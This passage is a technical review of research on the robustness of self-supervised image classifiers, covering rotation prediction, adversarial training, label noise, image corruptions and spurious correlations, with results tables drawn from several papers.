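Adding rotation prediction raised accuracy by 11.6 points for Gaussian noise, 11.4 for glass blur, 8.9 for both contrast and shot noise, and 4.2 for frost. Accuracy fell slightly for JPEG compression.

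Training with rotation prediction also exposes the network to rotated images, which the baseline never sees, so Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether this exposure alone could explain the gain. They retrained the baseline with rotation as ordinary data augmentation, without the prediction task, and its average accuracy on corrupted images fell from 72.3% to 63.7%. Augmentation trains the encoder to give a horse the same class at every angle, whereas rotation prediction trains it to preserve information about the angle.

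Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, reproduced the benefit with a different network, a 26-layer ResNet whose rotation branch had its own final layers. Joint training lowered the error on clean CIFAR-10 images from 8.9% to 8.1% and consistently improved on the baseline on corrupted images. The benefit was much smaller under a natural shift to video frames from seven classes that overlap with CIFAR-10, where accuracy rose from 41.4% to 42.4%.

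### Adversarial perturbations

To test resistance to adversarial perturbations, Hendrycks and colleagues added rotation prediction to *adversarial training*, which trains the network on images that an attack has already altered. Their attack was *projected gradient descent* (PGD). It starts from a random point near the image x and repeats the step

x ← Π( x + α · sign(gradient of the loss) )

Each step changes every colour value by a small amount α in whichever direction increases the loss. The projection Π then undoes any change beyond the budget, again 8 out of 255. Training used ten steps per image, and the final tests used 20 or 100.

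| Training | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 84.2% | 44.8% |
| Adversarial with rotation prediction | 83.5% | 50.4% |

The 20-step and 100-step PGD attacks gave the same accuracies, which suggests that more steps would not have broken the defence. Some defences appear to work only because they make the gradient useless to an attacker. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore also tested SPSA, an attack that doesn't need the model's gradient, and found that it did no more damage than PGD. The advantage of rotation prediction also grew as they allowed the attacker larger perturbations.

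Rotation prediction helped much less when added to TRADES, a stronger defence that modifies the adversarial training loss to manage the trade-off between accuracy on clean and attacked images. TRADES alone was about 6.6 points more accurate under attack than standard adversarial training. The best combination of TRADES and rotation prediction added only 1.22 points, for a total gain of 7.79. Most of the benefit that rotation prediction brings to standard adversarial training therefore seems to overlap with what TRADES already provides.

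### Wrong training labels

For the label-noise experiment, Hendrycks and colleagues kept each label with probability 1 − s and otherwise replaced it with a class drawn at random from all K classes, including the correct one. The probability that an image of class i receives label j is then entry (i, j) of the matrix

C = (1 − s) I + s 11ᵀ / K

Here I is the identity matrix and 11ᵀ is a matrix of ones. With ten classes and a strength s of 0.5, 55% of the labels are still correct. At a strength of 1, the labels contain no information about the images.

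The network trained for 100 passes through the data (*epochs*) on rotation prediction alone, then for 40 epochs on the combined loss with the noisy labels. Hendrycks and colleagues averaged the error on clean test images over eleven noise strengths from 0 to 1. They also tested *Gold Loss Correction* (GLC), which uses a small set of trusted labels to estimate how often each class is mislabelled and adjusts the training loss accordingly.

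| Correction for wrong labels | CIFAR-10 error: ordinary | CIFAR-10 error: with rotations | CIFAR-100 error: ordinary | CIFAR-100 error: with rotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.4% | 21.8% | 52.6% | 47.4% |
| GLC, 5% trusted labels | 14.6% | 10.5% | 48.3% | 43.2% |
| GLC, 10% trusted labels | 11.6% | 9.6% | 39.1% | 36.8% |

Without trusted labels, no method can beat chance at a strength of 1, so about 8 points of error in both CIFAR-10 averages in the top row are unavoidable. The average improvement at the other strengths is therefore larger than the difference between the two averages. On CIFAR-10, adding rotation prediction to GLC with 5% trusted labels also helped more than doubling the trusted labels did.

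With no wrong labels, however, the method raised the error by 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.3 points on CIFAR-100. Training for longer than 40 epochs could close this gap, but the network then began to fit the wrong labels. Part of the benefit may therefore come from the short second stage. The experiment also changes the pretraining and the auxiliary loss together, so it can't show how much either contributes by itself.

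### Why might predicting rotations help?

Hendrycks and colleagues propose three reasons for the improved robustness. One is that rotation prediction makes the encoder represent shape, because texture alone doesn't show how far an image has been rotated. If noise obscures a zebra's stripes, the classifier can still use the shape of the animal's body. The large gains on noise and glass blur fit this explanation, but the decline on JPEG compression doesn't, since compression also damages fine detail. None of the robustness experiments directly measures how much the classifier relies on shape.

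The auxiliary loss may also act as a *regulariser*, a constraint that discourages the network from relying on patterns that happen to work on its training images. The augmentation test rules out the simplest version of this idea, that exposure to rotated images is enough. But another auxiliary task might regularise the network equally well, and the paper's robustness experiments don't compare rotation prediction with other auxiliary tasks.

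The remaining explanation applies to label noise. Every rotation target is correct because the computer performed the rotation, so part of the training signal stays reliable however many class labels are wrong. *Countering Noisy Labels By Learning From Auxiliary Clean Labels* (2019) makes the same argument for adding rotation prediction to another method for noisy labels. The label experiment supports this explanation most directly, since rotations helped at every strength above 0.2 in every comparison. But it doesn't compare rotation prediction with a regulariser that provides no new targets.

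Sun and colleagues provide other evidence that learning to predict rotation helps classification. Before classifying a test image, they trained the encoder for ten more steps to predict the rotation of that single image, without using its label. Accuracy on the video frames rose from 42.4% to 45.2%. Accuracy for ships rose from 66.7% to 77.8% and for dogs from 15.5% to 21.6%, but it did not change for cars or aeroplanes. They suggest that rotation is a more meaningful task for ships and dogs than for aeroplanes. For a simple class of models, they also proved that this extra training helps when the rotation loss and the classification loss push the weights in similar directions.

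### Do other auxiliary tasks work as well?

Bui and Maifeld-Carucci (2022), in *Benchmark for Uncertainty & Robustness in Self-Supervised Learning*, compared four auxiliary tasks: rotation prediction, context prediction (predicting the relative position of two patches), jigsaw and a geometric task. In the geometric task, the network predicts which combination of rotation, scaling, shearing and shifting has altered the image. They trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a much smaller network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and averaged ten runs for each. The shifted test sets were CIFAR-10-C, its MNIST counterpart MNIST-C, and CIFAR-10.1, a set of about 2,000 new photographs of the CIFAR-10 classes.

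| Auxiliary task | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10-C accuracy | CIFAR-10.1 accuracy | MNIST-C accuracy | CIFAR-10-C ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 66.2% | 76.1% | 77.6% | 0.286 |
| Context | 72.2% | 58.1% | 61.2% | 71.8% | 0.366 |
| Rotation | 89.3% | 64.4% | 78.9% | 69.3% | 0.273 |
| Geometric | 89.1% | 68.7% | 79.3% | 72.3% | 0.258 |
| Jigsaw | 90.1% | 71.0% | 81.0% | 71.4% | 0.241 |

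Jigsaw was best on all three CIFAR test sets. Rotation prediction lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by 1.8 points, whereas in the 2019 experiment it raised accuracy by 4.6 points. Bui and Maifeld-Carucci gave the auxiliary loss a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.5 and used eight angles instead of four. Turning a square image by 45 degrees moves its corners out of the frame, which may give the network a shortcut for recognising the angle. Their baseline was also about 8 points less accurate on clean images than the 2019 baseline. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results, so the 4.6-point gain may depend on details of the training.

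Even jigsaw's 4.8-point gain on corrupted images may partly reflect better accuracy overall. Accuracy on clean images also rose, by 3.3 points, and more accurate models usually do better under shift. In the 2019 experiment, by contrast, the 4.6-point gain came with a rise of only 0.8 points on clean images.

All four tasks reduced accuracy on MNIST-C by 5 to 8 points, although accuracy on clean digits stayed near 99%. Bui and Maifeld-Carucci point out that these images have no background. Some of the tasks also suit digits poorly, because an upside-down 6 looks like a 9 and an upside-down 0 still looks much like a 0.

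Calibration improved on the CIFAR test sets with every task except context prediction. For jigsaw, the ECE on CIFAR-10-C fell from 0.286 to 0.241, which is still large. At 71% accuracy, an ECE that high means an average confidence of about 95% if the network is overconfident throughout. Bui and Maifeld-Carucci caution that the improvement may be a side effect of higher accuracy, but rotation prediction lowered both ECE and accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. They also found that the networks often put nearly all the probability on one class even for shifted images, so their confidence was little help in detecting a shift. On MNIST-C, calibration got worse with all four tasks.

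Munia, Nayla and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning*, compared training on both tasks together with pretraining first for eight methods, including rotation prediction, SimCLR and MAE. The better choice varied with the task, the number of labels and the type of image. Their classification comparison gives joint training an advantage, because they froze the pretrained encoder but let joint training adapt its encoder to the labels.

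### Pretraining and wrong labels since 2019

In later work on label noise, researchers mostly pretrain a model before training it on labels alone, which shows whether pretraining helps without an auxiliary loss. In *Pre-Train To Gain*, Szczecina, Pellegrino and Fieguth (2025) pretrained a ResNet-18 with SimCLR for 100 epochs on the CIFAR-10 images, then trained it on noisy labels for 10 epochs. They compared it with the same network trained on the noisy labels without pretraining.

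| Share of wrong labels | No pretraining | Supervised ImageNet pretraining | SimCLR on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.3% | 89.4% | 88.6% |
| 40% | 73.0% | 81.9% | 82.8% |
| 60% | 59.5% | 74.0% | 77.5% |
| 80% | 27.3% | 33.7% | 57.2% |

Even with 80% wrong labels, a network can learn the classes, because the correct label remains more common than any single wrong one. An encoder that already groups similar images relies less on the labels to find the groups. Ten epochs is little training for a network that starts from random weights, so Szczecina and colleagues also trained for 100 epochs on CIFAR-100 with 60% wrong labels. The pretrained network still reached higher accuracy and memorised the wrong labels more slowly.

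Random label errors are easier to overcome than human ones, which tend to confuse similar classes. On a version of CIFAR-10 with about 40% human labelling errors, Szczecina and colleagues found a gain of 6.0 points, compared with 9.8 points for random errors at the same rate. Similarly, in *How does self-supervised pretraining improve robustness against noisy labels*, Khanal, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024) found that pretraining on medical images helped less when they swapped labels only between related classes, such as COVID-19 and other lung infections. If more than half the labels in such a pair are swapped, most of them are wrong, and better features can't reveal which label is correct.

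The choice of pretraining task also mattered when Khanal and colleagues tested eight methods on five medical datasets, combining each with training procedures designed for noisy labels. Contrastive methods, which they take to include Barlow Twins, worked best. Rotation prediction also helped, but jigsaw and methods that generate or reconstruct images did worse than no pretraining. So jigsaw helped with corrupted CIFAR-10 images but not with wrong labels in medical images.

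A large self-supervised model can be more sensitive to wrong labels than a supervised one. In *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification*, Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three pretrained vision transformers on 15,000 chest X-rays with eleven possible labels. They measured the average AUROC over the labels, where AUROC is the probability that an X-ray with a finding scores higher than one without it.

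| Pretrained model | AUROC, clean labels | AUROC, 40% noise | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, supervised | 86.4% | 80.7% | 5.6 |
| DINOv2 | 89.0% | 80.3% | 8.7 |
| DINOv3 | 90.3% | 77.9% | 12.4 |

DINOv3 was best with clean labels and worst at 40% noise, but this reversal comes from one dataset. The trend also isn't smooth, since DINOv3's lead over the ImageNet model grew from 3.9 points with clean labels to 7.3 points at 20% noise before it reversed. The ImageNet model's implied score rose from about 77% at 20% noise to 80.7% at 40%, which is hard to explain as an effect of the noise. The published confidence intervals come from resampling the test images, so they don't cover variation between training runs. A single finding, atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), accounts for about 3 of the 6.8 points by which DINOv3 fell further than the ImageNet model.

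The setting also differs from the 2019 experiment. Hendrycks and colleagues compared rotation training with a network that had no pretraining, whereas all three X-ray models had been pretrained on large collections of ordinary photographs. Their rotation loss also kept providing correct targets while the network learned from noisy labels, but in the X-ray study the noisy labels were the only training signal during fine-tuning and could change the whole encoder. The type of noise differed as well. According to the X-ray study's methods section, 40% noise meant removing 40% of the positive labels for each abnormality and adding false positive labels to 10% of the X-rays without it, although a figure caption describes the noise as symmetric.

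Szczecina and colleagues provide some evidence that both the pretraining images and fine-tuning affect robustness to wrong labels. On satellite images, they compared the published DINOv2 model with an encoder pretrained only on the satellite images, using a smaller-scale version of DINOv2 training. With 40% of the labels wrong, the published model lost 3.8 points of accuracy after fine-tuning, but only 1.9 points when they froze the encoder and trained a linear probe. The encoder pretrained on the satellite images lost 2.0 points even with fine-tuning. The X-ray study has no similar comparison because it did not test an encoder pretrained on medical images.

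## Are contrastive features more robust to corrupted images than supervised ones?

Self-supervised encoders usually lose a smaller share of their accuracy than supervised ones when a later task uses corrupted images, although part of this advantage comes from how researchers measure it. Shuffling or darkening the pretraining images harms contrastive learning more than supervised learning, but replacing them with synthetic images or making some classes rare harms it less.

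These comparisons come mainly from *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* The paper uses "contrastive" broadly to mean any method that compares two views of an image, including methods without explicit negatives, such as BYOL, Barlow Twins and DINO.

### Two tests and five corruptions

The *downstream* test uses encoders pretrained on clean ImageNet images and corrupts the dataset of a later task. The *pretraining* test corrupts the pretraining images and compares encoders trained on them with encoders trained on clean images. Both tests measure the relative drop in accuracy.

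- Gamma distortion replaces each colour value x, on the scale from 0 to 255, with 255 · (x/255)^γ, rounded down. A γ of 0.2 brightens a mid-grey of 128 to 222. A γ of 5 darkens it to 8 and turns every value up to 84 into 0, which erases detail in the shadows.
- Global shuffling cuts each image into square tiles and rearranges the tiles.
- Local shuffling leaves the tiles in place but rearranges the pixels inside each one.
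- Synthetic replacement swaps the photographs for images from a generative network.
- Class imbalance makes some classes much rarer than others.

The downstream test uses only gamma distortion and shuffling. It applies the same γ or shuffling order to every image in a dataset, whereas augmentation draws a new random change for each image. The labelled images used by the nearest-neighbour classifier therefore seem to have the same corruption as the test images. On ImageNet-C, by contrast, the classifier has usually been trained only on clean images. People can't recognise a heavily shuffled cat, but the classifier can if the features of shuffled cats are closer to each other than to those of shuffled dogs. The test therefore measures how much information about the class remains in the frozen features, not how well a classifier handles corruption it wasn't trained on.

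### Corrupted images in a later task

The downstream test compared two supervised ResNet-50s with nine self-supervised ones on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 (ten classes of larger images) and collections of car and aircraft models. On average across two gamma and four shuffling settings, the supervised encoders lost 39.8% and 40.7% of their accuracy, while the self-supervised encoders lost between 32.8% and 36.5%.

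Relative drops can make an encoder look robust merely because its clean accuracy is low. Under the stronger local shuffling, a supervised encoder and a MoCo-v2 encoder both classified 10.0% of the aircraft correctly. The supervised encoder's relative drop was 75.2%, because it started at 40.3%, while MoCo-v2's was only 60.2%, because it started at 25.2%. Averaging the accuracies in the paper's appendix over all five datasets shows how much this matters:

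| Encoder | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Average relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 63.0% | 39.8% | 39.8% |
| Barlow Twins | 60.9% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| SwAV (better of two) | 58.9% | 40.0% | 34.5% |
| SimCLR-v2 | 57.9% | 37.6% | 36.5% |
| MoCo-v2 (weaker of two) | 53.3% | 36.4% | 32.8% |

This MoCo-v2 encoder had the smallest relative drop of all eleven, yet it was less accurate on corrupted images than the supervised encoder. Barlow Twins was more accurate than the supervised encoder on these images, but only by about a point.

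Comparing encoders with similar clean accuracy is fairer. DeepCluster-v2, which groups images into clusters much as SwAV does, came within a point of the supervised encoder on clean images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the aircraft collection. Its relative drops in accuracy on corrupted images were smaller by 3.3, 4.2 and 1.0 points respectively. The self-supervised advantage is therefore probably real, but smaller than in the overall averages.

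### What do the transformer results suggest about training recipes?

The paper repeated the downstream test with vision transformers. Two of them, ViT and DeiT, learned from labels. DeiT has essentially the same architecture as ViT but is trained with much stronger augmentation and regularisation.

| Encoder | STL-10 clean accuracy | STL-10 drop | CIFAR-10 drop | CIFAR-100 drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
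| ViT, supervised | 98.9% | 27.1% | 32.3% | 49.0% |
| DeiT, supervised | 98.6% | 23.3% | 25.0% | 37.7% |
| MoCo-v3 | 97.9% | 22.3% | 22.9% | 36.2% |
| DINO | 98.9% | 20.1% | 20.9% | 33.7% |
| MAE | 90.7% | 27.2% | 20.0% | 29.0% |

On all three datasets, the gap between the two supervised encoders, ViT and DeiT, was larger than the gap between DeiT and either MoCo-v3 or DINO. Comparing the self-supervised encoders with only the original ViT would have overstated the benefit of self-supervision, since a better supervised recipe can achieve most of the same gain. DeiT's advantage over ViT was greatest for gamma distortion. At a γ of 0.2 on CIFAR-10, ViT lost 24.2% of its accuracy, while DeiT lost 4.9%. The two were much closer under the strongest shuffling of STL-10 images. Augmentation could explain this pattern, because it often varies brightness and colour but rarely shuffles an image, though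 the two encoders may differ in other ways too.

DINO was still more accurate than DeiT under all six corruptions of STL-10. The two models had almost the same clean accuracy, so DINO's advantage there doesn't depend on the choice of measure.

MAE's small drops on the CIFAR datasets are misleading. Its CIFAR-100 accuracy fell from 53.7% to an average of 38.1% on corrupted images, a relative drop of only 29.0%, but the supervised ViT did better on the same images, averaging 40.8%. Nearest-neighbour evaluation also suits MAE badly because its training doesn't require images of the same class to have similar features.

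### Does the advantage appear on ordinary noise and blur?

In *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (2020), Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues tested eight contrastive encoders with linear heads and 24 supervised networks on 12 kinds of degraded image. Five of the eight encoders were no more robust than the supervised networks. The other three, all versions of SimCLR, did much better with uniform noise, low contrast and images filtered to leave only fine detail. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) later attributed SimCLR's advantage to its augmentations, since supervised networks with the same augmentations did equally well.

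The supervised and contrastive networks also made similar mistakes. As the noise increased, all the networks whose errors Geirhos and colleagues examined in detail began to give one answer for almost every image, "knife" for the supervised ResNet-50 and "clock" for three contrastive encoders. People spread their errors much more evenly. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, found that rotation prediction improved performance on CIFAR-10-C, though their network trained on labels at the same time.

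In *Can Self-Supervised Representation Learning Methods Withstand Distribution Shifts and Corruptions?*, Chhipa, Holmgren and colleagues (2023) trained linear heads on six frozen self-supervised ResNet-50s and tested them on 19 ImageNet-C corruptions at five severities. At low severity, SwAV and DINO made the fewest errors, followed by BYOL and Barlow Twins, then SimCLR and SimSiam. At the highest severity, all six did about equally badly. Averaged over all corruptions and severities, SwAV misclassified 70.5% of the images and SimCLR 76.0%. The ranking may partly reflect training length, which ranged from 100 epochs for SimSiam to 800 for DINO.

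A higher severity level is not always harder. For snow, all the encoders did worse at level 2 than at level 3, and Chhipa and colleagues found that the level-2 images were also less similar to the originals than the level-3 images were.

Their table can't show whether supervised or self-supervised training is more robust. The supervised ResNet-50's score of 76.7 is worse than those of all six self-supervised encoders, but it is a mean corruption error, which is measured relative to AlexNet. The self-supervised scores are mostly identical to the encoders' plain average errors. AlexNet doesn't misclassify every image, so the supervised network's plain error must be below 76.7%, and it may have been more accurate than all six.

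Siméoni and colleagues report that DINOv3, a self-supervised model, was more robust on ImageNet-C than every other model they compared, although it also differs from them in size and training data.

### What can an accuracy drop hide?

A fall in accuracy is a net figure. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, write it as

clean accuracy − corrupted accuracy = h − r

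Here h is the share of images that a classifier gets right when clean and wrong when corrupted, and r is the share that change from wrong to right. A 15-point drop in accuracy can mean 15 new errors per 100 images and no corrections, or 25 new errors and 10 corrections. In the downstream test, Barlow Twins' accuracy on aircraft rose from 39.2% to 43.1% when a γ of 0.2 brightened the images, so the corrections must have outnumbered the new errors. Counting the corrections and new errors requires comparing the clean and corrupted predictions for each image.

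Wei and colleagues also tested whether synthetic corruptions help predict failures on real degraded images. They took pictures that a classifier recognised when clean and ranked them by the average probability it gave to the true class under 18 synthetic corruptions. They then checked which of these pictures the classifier got wrong when they were photographed from a screen or a print. Across 44 classifiers, the 20% of pictures ranked riskiest accounted for 67% of the failures on mildly degraded screen photographs and 45% on mildly degraded print photographs. When the pictures were ranked by confidence on the clean version instead, the shares were 58% and 36%.

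On the most degraded print photographs, however, the synthetic ranking had an AUROC of 51%, close to chance. Synthetic corruptions may therefore be a reasonable guide to mild real damage but a poor guide to severe damage. The 44 classifiers include versions of DINOv2, DINOv3 and MAE, but they differ in too many ways for comparing them to isolate the effect of self-supervised pretraining.

### Does spreading out the features make them more robust?

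*Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* suggests that contrastive encoders do better on corrupted images because their features are more spread out. It measures the spread by U, the negated uniformity loss, so a higher U means a more even spread. During training on CIFAR-10, U rose to nearly 3 for MoCo-v2, while supervised methods ended between 1.25 and 2.2. Features within each class spread out under MoCo-v2 and bunched together under supervised training. If corruption removes the few features that a supervised encoder uses to separate the classes, the encoder has less other information to use.

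A small intervention tested this idea by training a supervised ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an extra loss term, weighted at 0.01, that rewarded a higher U. A second version penalised a higher U instead.

| Supervised training | Clean | γ = 5 | Local shuffling | Global shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.2% | 72.9% | 37.9% | 39.7% |
| Uniformity rewarded | 94.2% | 74.5% | 42.2% | 44.3% |
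| Uniformity penalised | 94.6% | 71.5% | 36.2% | 37.9% |

Accuracy on corrupted images moved in the predicted direction all six times. Clean accuracy hardly changed, so the problem with relative drops doesn't arise. These results are better evidence than the correlation between methods, but they come from one small network and one dataset. Even the improved encoder lost more than half its accuracy under shuffling.

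*Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020) used labels to treat all images of a class as positives for each other, and reported lower corruption errors on ImageNet-C than ordinary supervised training. Yet in the CIFAR-10 measurements, this loss also bunched the features of each class together. A wide spread within classes may help, but it is evidently not the only way to gain robustness.

### Corrupted pretraining images

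The advantage reverses when the pretraining images are corrupted. The paper compares supervised and MoCo-v2 encoders trained on corrupted versions of ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with each encoder tested on images that have the same corruption as its training set.

| Corruption | Supervised drop | MoCo-v2 drop |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.2 | 4.5% | 10.2% |
| γ = 5 | 8.8% | 15.6% |
| Global shuffling, 4 tiles | 12.7% | 39.6% |
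| Global shuffling, 16 tiles | 18.5% | 51.8% |
| Global shuffling, 64 tiles | 24.5% | 58.4% |
| Local shuffling, mild | 2.3% | 6.8% |
| Local shuffling, medium | 5.7% | 14.4% |
| Local shuffling, strong | 11.1% | 27.1% |

MoCo-v2's accuracy dropped by 28.0% on average, compared with 11.0% for supervised training. The paper reports 6.65% for supervised training, but that figure averages only the two gamma settings, not all eight drops. Supervised training was more robust under every corruption. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy dropped by 16.7% on average, compared with 20.3% to 25.2% for MoCo-v2, BYOL, Barlow Twins and DINO. Clean accuracies were similar in most of these comparisons, and repeated MoCo-v2 runs varied by much less than the gaps between methods.

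With a small vision transformer, the difference nearly disappeared. Shuffling patches reduced the supervised encoder's accuracy by 14.4% and MoCo-v3's by 16.3%, while a strong gamma distortion reduced the supervised encoder's accuracy more. A transformer cuts the image into patches and learns to use each patch's position, so rearranging them disrupts it less.

The paper attributes the effect of shuffling to a conflict with random cropping. Two crops of an ordinary photograph usually show overlapping parts of one scene. After shuffling, each crop contains pieces of unrelated tiles, cut at arbitrary places, and MoCo-v2 has to match two such crops. Supervised training can rely on the label instead, and can even work without augmentation.

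To test this, the experimenters reversed the order in training, cropping and augmenting each CIFAR-10 image before shuffling it, so every view had the same arrangement of tiles. Across four shuffling settings, MoCo-v2's average drop shrank from about 23% to 6%, slightly below the 8% for supervised training with the same order. The conflict with augmentation therefore explains most of MoCo-v2's weakness to shuffling. Reversing the order isn't a practical remedy, though, because real images are already damaged when training begins.

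Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, give a more general argument. In their linear model, each training image is x + ε, where x carries the useful information and ε is noise in other directions. Augmentation adds further random variation, including more noise of the same kind as ε, scaled by a number α. They prove that, with enough data, a supervised model learns to ignore ε whatever the value of α, because the noise doesn't predict the labels. A self-supervised model has no labels to show which variation is irrelevant, so it can fail to ignore ε even with unlimited data if α is too small.

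Their experiments on corrupted CIFAR-10 images fit the theory. Fog degraded the features of VICReg, a relative of Barlow Twins, far more than supervised features, and adding mild fog to VICReg's augmentations improved the separation between classes. They also found BYOL and DINO much more robust to severe corruption of this kind than MAE, which learns by reconstructing pixels.

### Synthetic images and rare classes

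Changes to the dataset as a whole had the opposite effect. In one experiment, a generative network trained on CIFAR-10 produced synthetic images to replace the training set. Pretraining on these instead of the originals reduced accuracy, averaged over three test sets, by 7.71% for the supervised encoder and only 0.93% for MoCo-v2. On real CIFAR-10 images, the supervised encoder fell from 87.8% to 80.0% and MoCo-v2 from 82.6% to 82.2%, which left MoCo-v2 ahead. The generator produced each image for a chosen class, so an image that didn't look much like a cat could still be labeled "cat". Such errors can mislead supervised training but not MoCo-v2, which doesn't use labels. This may explain part of the difference, though the experiment didn't test it.

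To test class imbalance, the paper trained encoders on two ImageNet subsets of 115,000 images each, one balanced and the other with between 5 and 1,280 images per class. Each encoder was then given a linear head trained on balanced data, so any loss came from the features. Imbalance reduced the supervised encoder's accuracy from 46.4% to 44.9%, a relative drop of 3.17%, and MoCo-v2's from 32.4% to 32.1%, a drop of 0.71%. In classes with fewer than 20 images, the supervised encoder lost 8.61%, while MoCo-v2 improved slightly but was still 10 points less accurate than the supervised encoder.

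In *Self-supervised Learning is More Robust to Dataset Imbalance*, Liu, HaoChen and colleagues (2021) pretrained MoCo v2 and SimSiam on balanced and imbalanced versions of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, keeping the number of images equal within each pair. In every configuration, imbalance harmed the self-supervised encoder less than the supervised one. For MoCo v2, average accuracy after fine-tuning on birds, cars, aircraft and pets was 80.3% with imbalanced pretraining and 80.2% with balanced.

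They propose that self-supervised encoders learn features from the common classes that also help with the rare ones. Their simplest model has two common classes and one rare class, with e₁ and e₂ as perpendicular directions:

common classes: x = ±e₁ − qτe₂ + noise

rare class: x = e₂ + noise

Here q is randomly 0 or 1, and τ is a large number. Only e₁ separates the two common classes, so supervised training learns e₁ and then mostly memorises the few rare examples. A self-supervised encoder also learns e₂, because it captures variation in the data and the common images vary greatly along that direction. Liu and colleagues prove that, as the number of dimensions grows, the self-supervised features capture almost all of e₂ and the supervised features almost none of it.

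They illustrated this with altered CIFAR-10 images. In five common classes, the left half of the picture determined the label and the right half came from a random image. In five rare classes, with only ten pictures each, the left half was blank and the right half determined the label. After pretraining, they trained a linear classifier on many rare-class images. It reached 70.1% accuracy with SimCLR's features and 44.3% with supervised ones. They designed the images to exaggerate the effect, so the result supports the mechanism but doesn't show how large the benefit is on ordinary photographs.

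Assran, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) found in *The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning* that class imbalance within training batches harms contrastive learning. They left the ImageNet dataset unchanged but filled each SimCLR training batch with images from only eight classes, instead of 960. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by 11.2 points. With only two classes per batch, it fell by 17.7 points for VICReg and another method that compares views. These losses reward features that spread a batch out evenly. In a batch of 4,096 images from eight classes, each class has about 512 images, and the encoder has to separate them by details that have little to do with what they show. Accuracy fell by only 0.1 points for MAE, whose loss doesn't compare images with each other.

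This doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues, who changed how common each class was in the whole dataset and compared the result with supervised training. Assran and colleagues changed the mix of classes within each batch and had no supervised comparison. Contrastive pretraining may thus handle rare classes better than supervised training, yet still do worse when its batches contain too little variety. *Unsupervised Contrastive Learning Using Out-Of-Distribution Data for Long-Tailed Dataset* (2025) adds unlabelled images from outside the original dataset to compensate for class imbalance.

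## Does learning without labels avoid misleading correlations in the training data?

When a misleading feature perfectly predicts the training labels, self-supervised encoders are more likely than supervised ones to retain other features that also identify the class. But a classifier trained on top of the encoder with the same biased data usually still relies on the misleading feature, so most of the advantage appears only after researchers retrain the classifier on unbiased data.

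The main evidence comes from Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?* They tested the hypothesis that supervised training keeps only the features needed to identify the class, so it may learn only the easier of two equally predictive features.

They compared a supervised network with three self-supervised methods (SimCLR, SimSiam and BYOL) and four *autoencoders*, which compress an image into a short vector and then reconstruct the image from it. All eight used the same kinds of augmentation, which removes a confounder that affects many other comparisons. The tests used four datasets:

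- MNIST-CIFAR joins a handwritten digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph. In training, every 0 appears with a car and every 1 with a plane. The shifted images pair digits and photographs at random.
- CdSprites contains simple coloured shapes. In training, each shape has its own colour, while the shifted images have random colours.
- Camelyon17, from WILDS, contains tissue slides from several hospitals. The task is to detect breast cancer.
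- FMoW, also from WILDS, contains satellite images from different regions and years. The task is to classify land use, and the measure is accuracy in the worst region.

Shi and colleagues also left out some training images from Camelyon17 and FMoW so that they could adjust the correlation r between an image's label and where it came from. With two hospitals and an r of 1, for example, all the cancerous tissue would come from one hospital and all the healthy tissue from the other.

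### Separating the encoder from the head

A classifier can fail under shift because its encoder lacks the useful feature or because its head doesn't use it. To tell these apart, Shi and colleagues froze each encoder f and trained two linear heads on it. The head c_i learned from ordinary, in-distribution images, and c_o learned from a small set of labelled images from the shifted distribution. If acc_i and acc_o are accuracy on ordinary and shifted test images, the usual drop in accuracy is

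drop = acc_i(f, c_i) − acc_o(f, c_i)

Adding and subtracting acc_o(f, c_o) splits the drop into two parts:

head bias b = acc_o(f, c_o) − acc_o(f, c_i)

shift sensitivity s = acc_i(f, c_i) − acc_o(f, c_o)

drop = b + s

Head bias is the accuracy that retraining the head recovers, and shift sensitivity is the loss that remains. The paper calls the whole drop "effective robustness", but unlike that of Taori and colleagues, its measure does not use a trend line as a baseline.

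Shi and colleagues report b, s and the accuracy of the retrained head. Subtracting b from that accuracy gives the result with the ordinary head, and adding s gives the accuracy on ordinary images. The figures in the table are calculated this way from the averages for each type of encoder. The task is to recognise the harder feature, which is the photograph in MNIST-CIFAR and the shape in CdSprites.

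| Dataset | Encoder | Ordinary images | Shifted images, ordinary head | Shifted images, retrained head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-CIFAR | Self-supervised | 99.8% | 51.3% | 86.1% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | Autoencoder | 99.9% | 50.6% | 79.9% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | Supervised | 99.1% | 50.7% | 51.5% |
| CdSprites | Self-supervised | 100.0% | 33.4% | 82.7% |
| CdSprites | Autoencoder | 100.0% | 33.4% | 52.5% |
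| CdSprites | Supervised | 100.0% | 33.3% | 44.0% |

Every classifier with an ordinary head performed at about chance, which is 50% on MNIST-CIFAR and 33.3% on CdSprites. On MNIST-CIFAR, accuracy fell by 48.5 points with self-supervised features and 48.4 with supervised ones, so the two would look equally vulnerable without a retrained head. Retraining the head showed that the self-supervised encoders had kept much of the information about the photograph, which the ordinary head had not used. The supervised encoder had kept almost none that a linear head could use.

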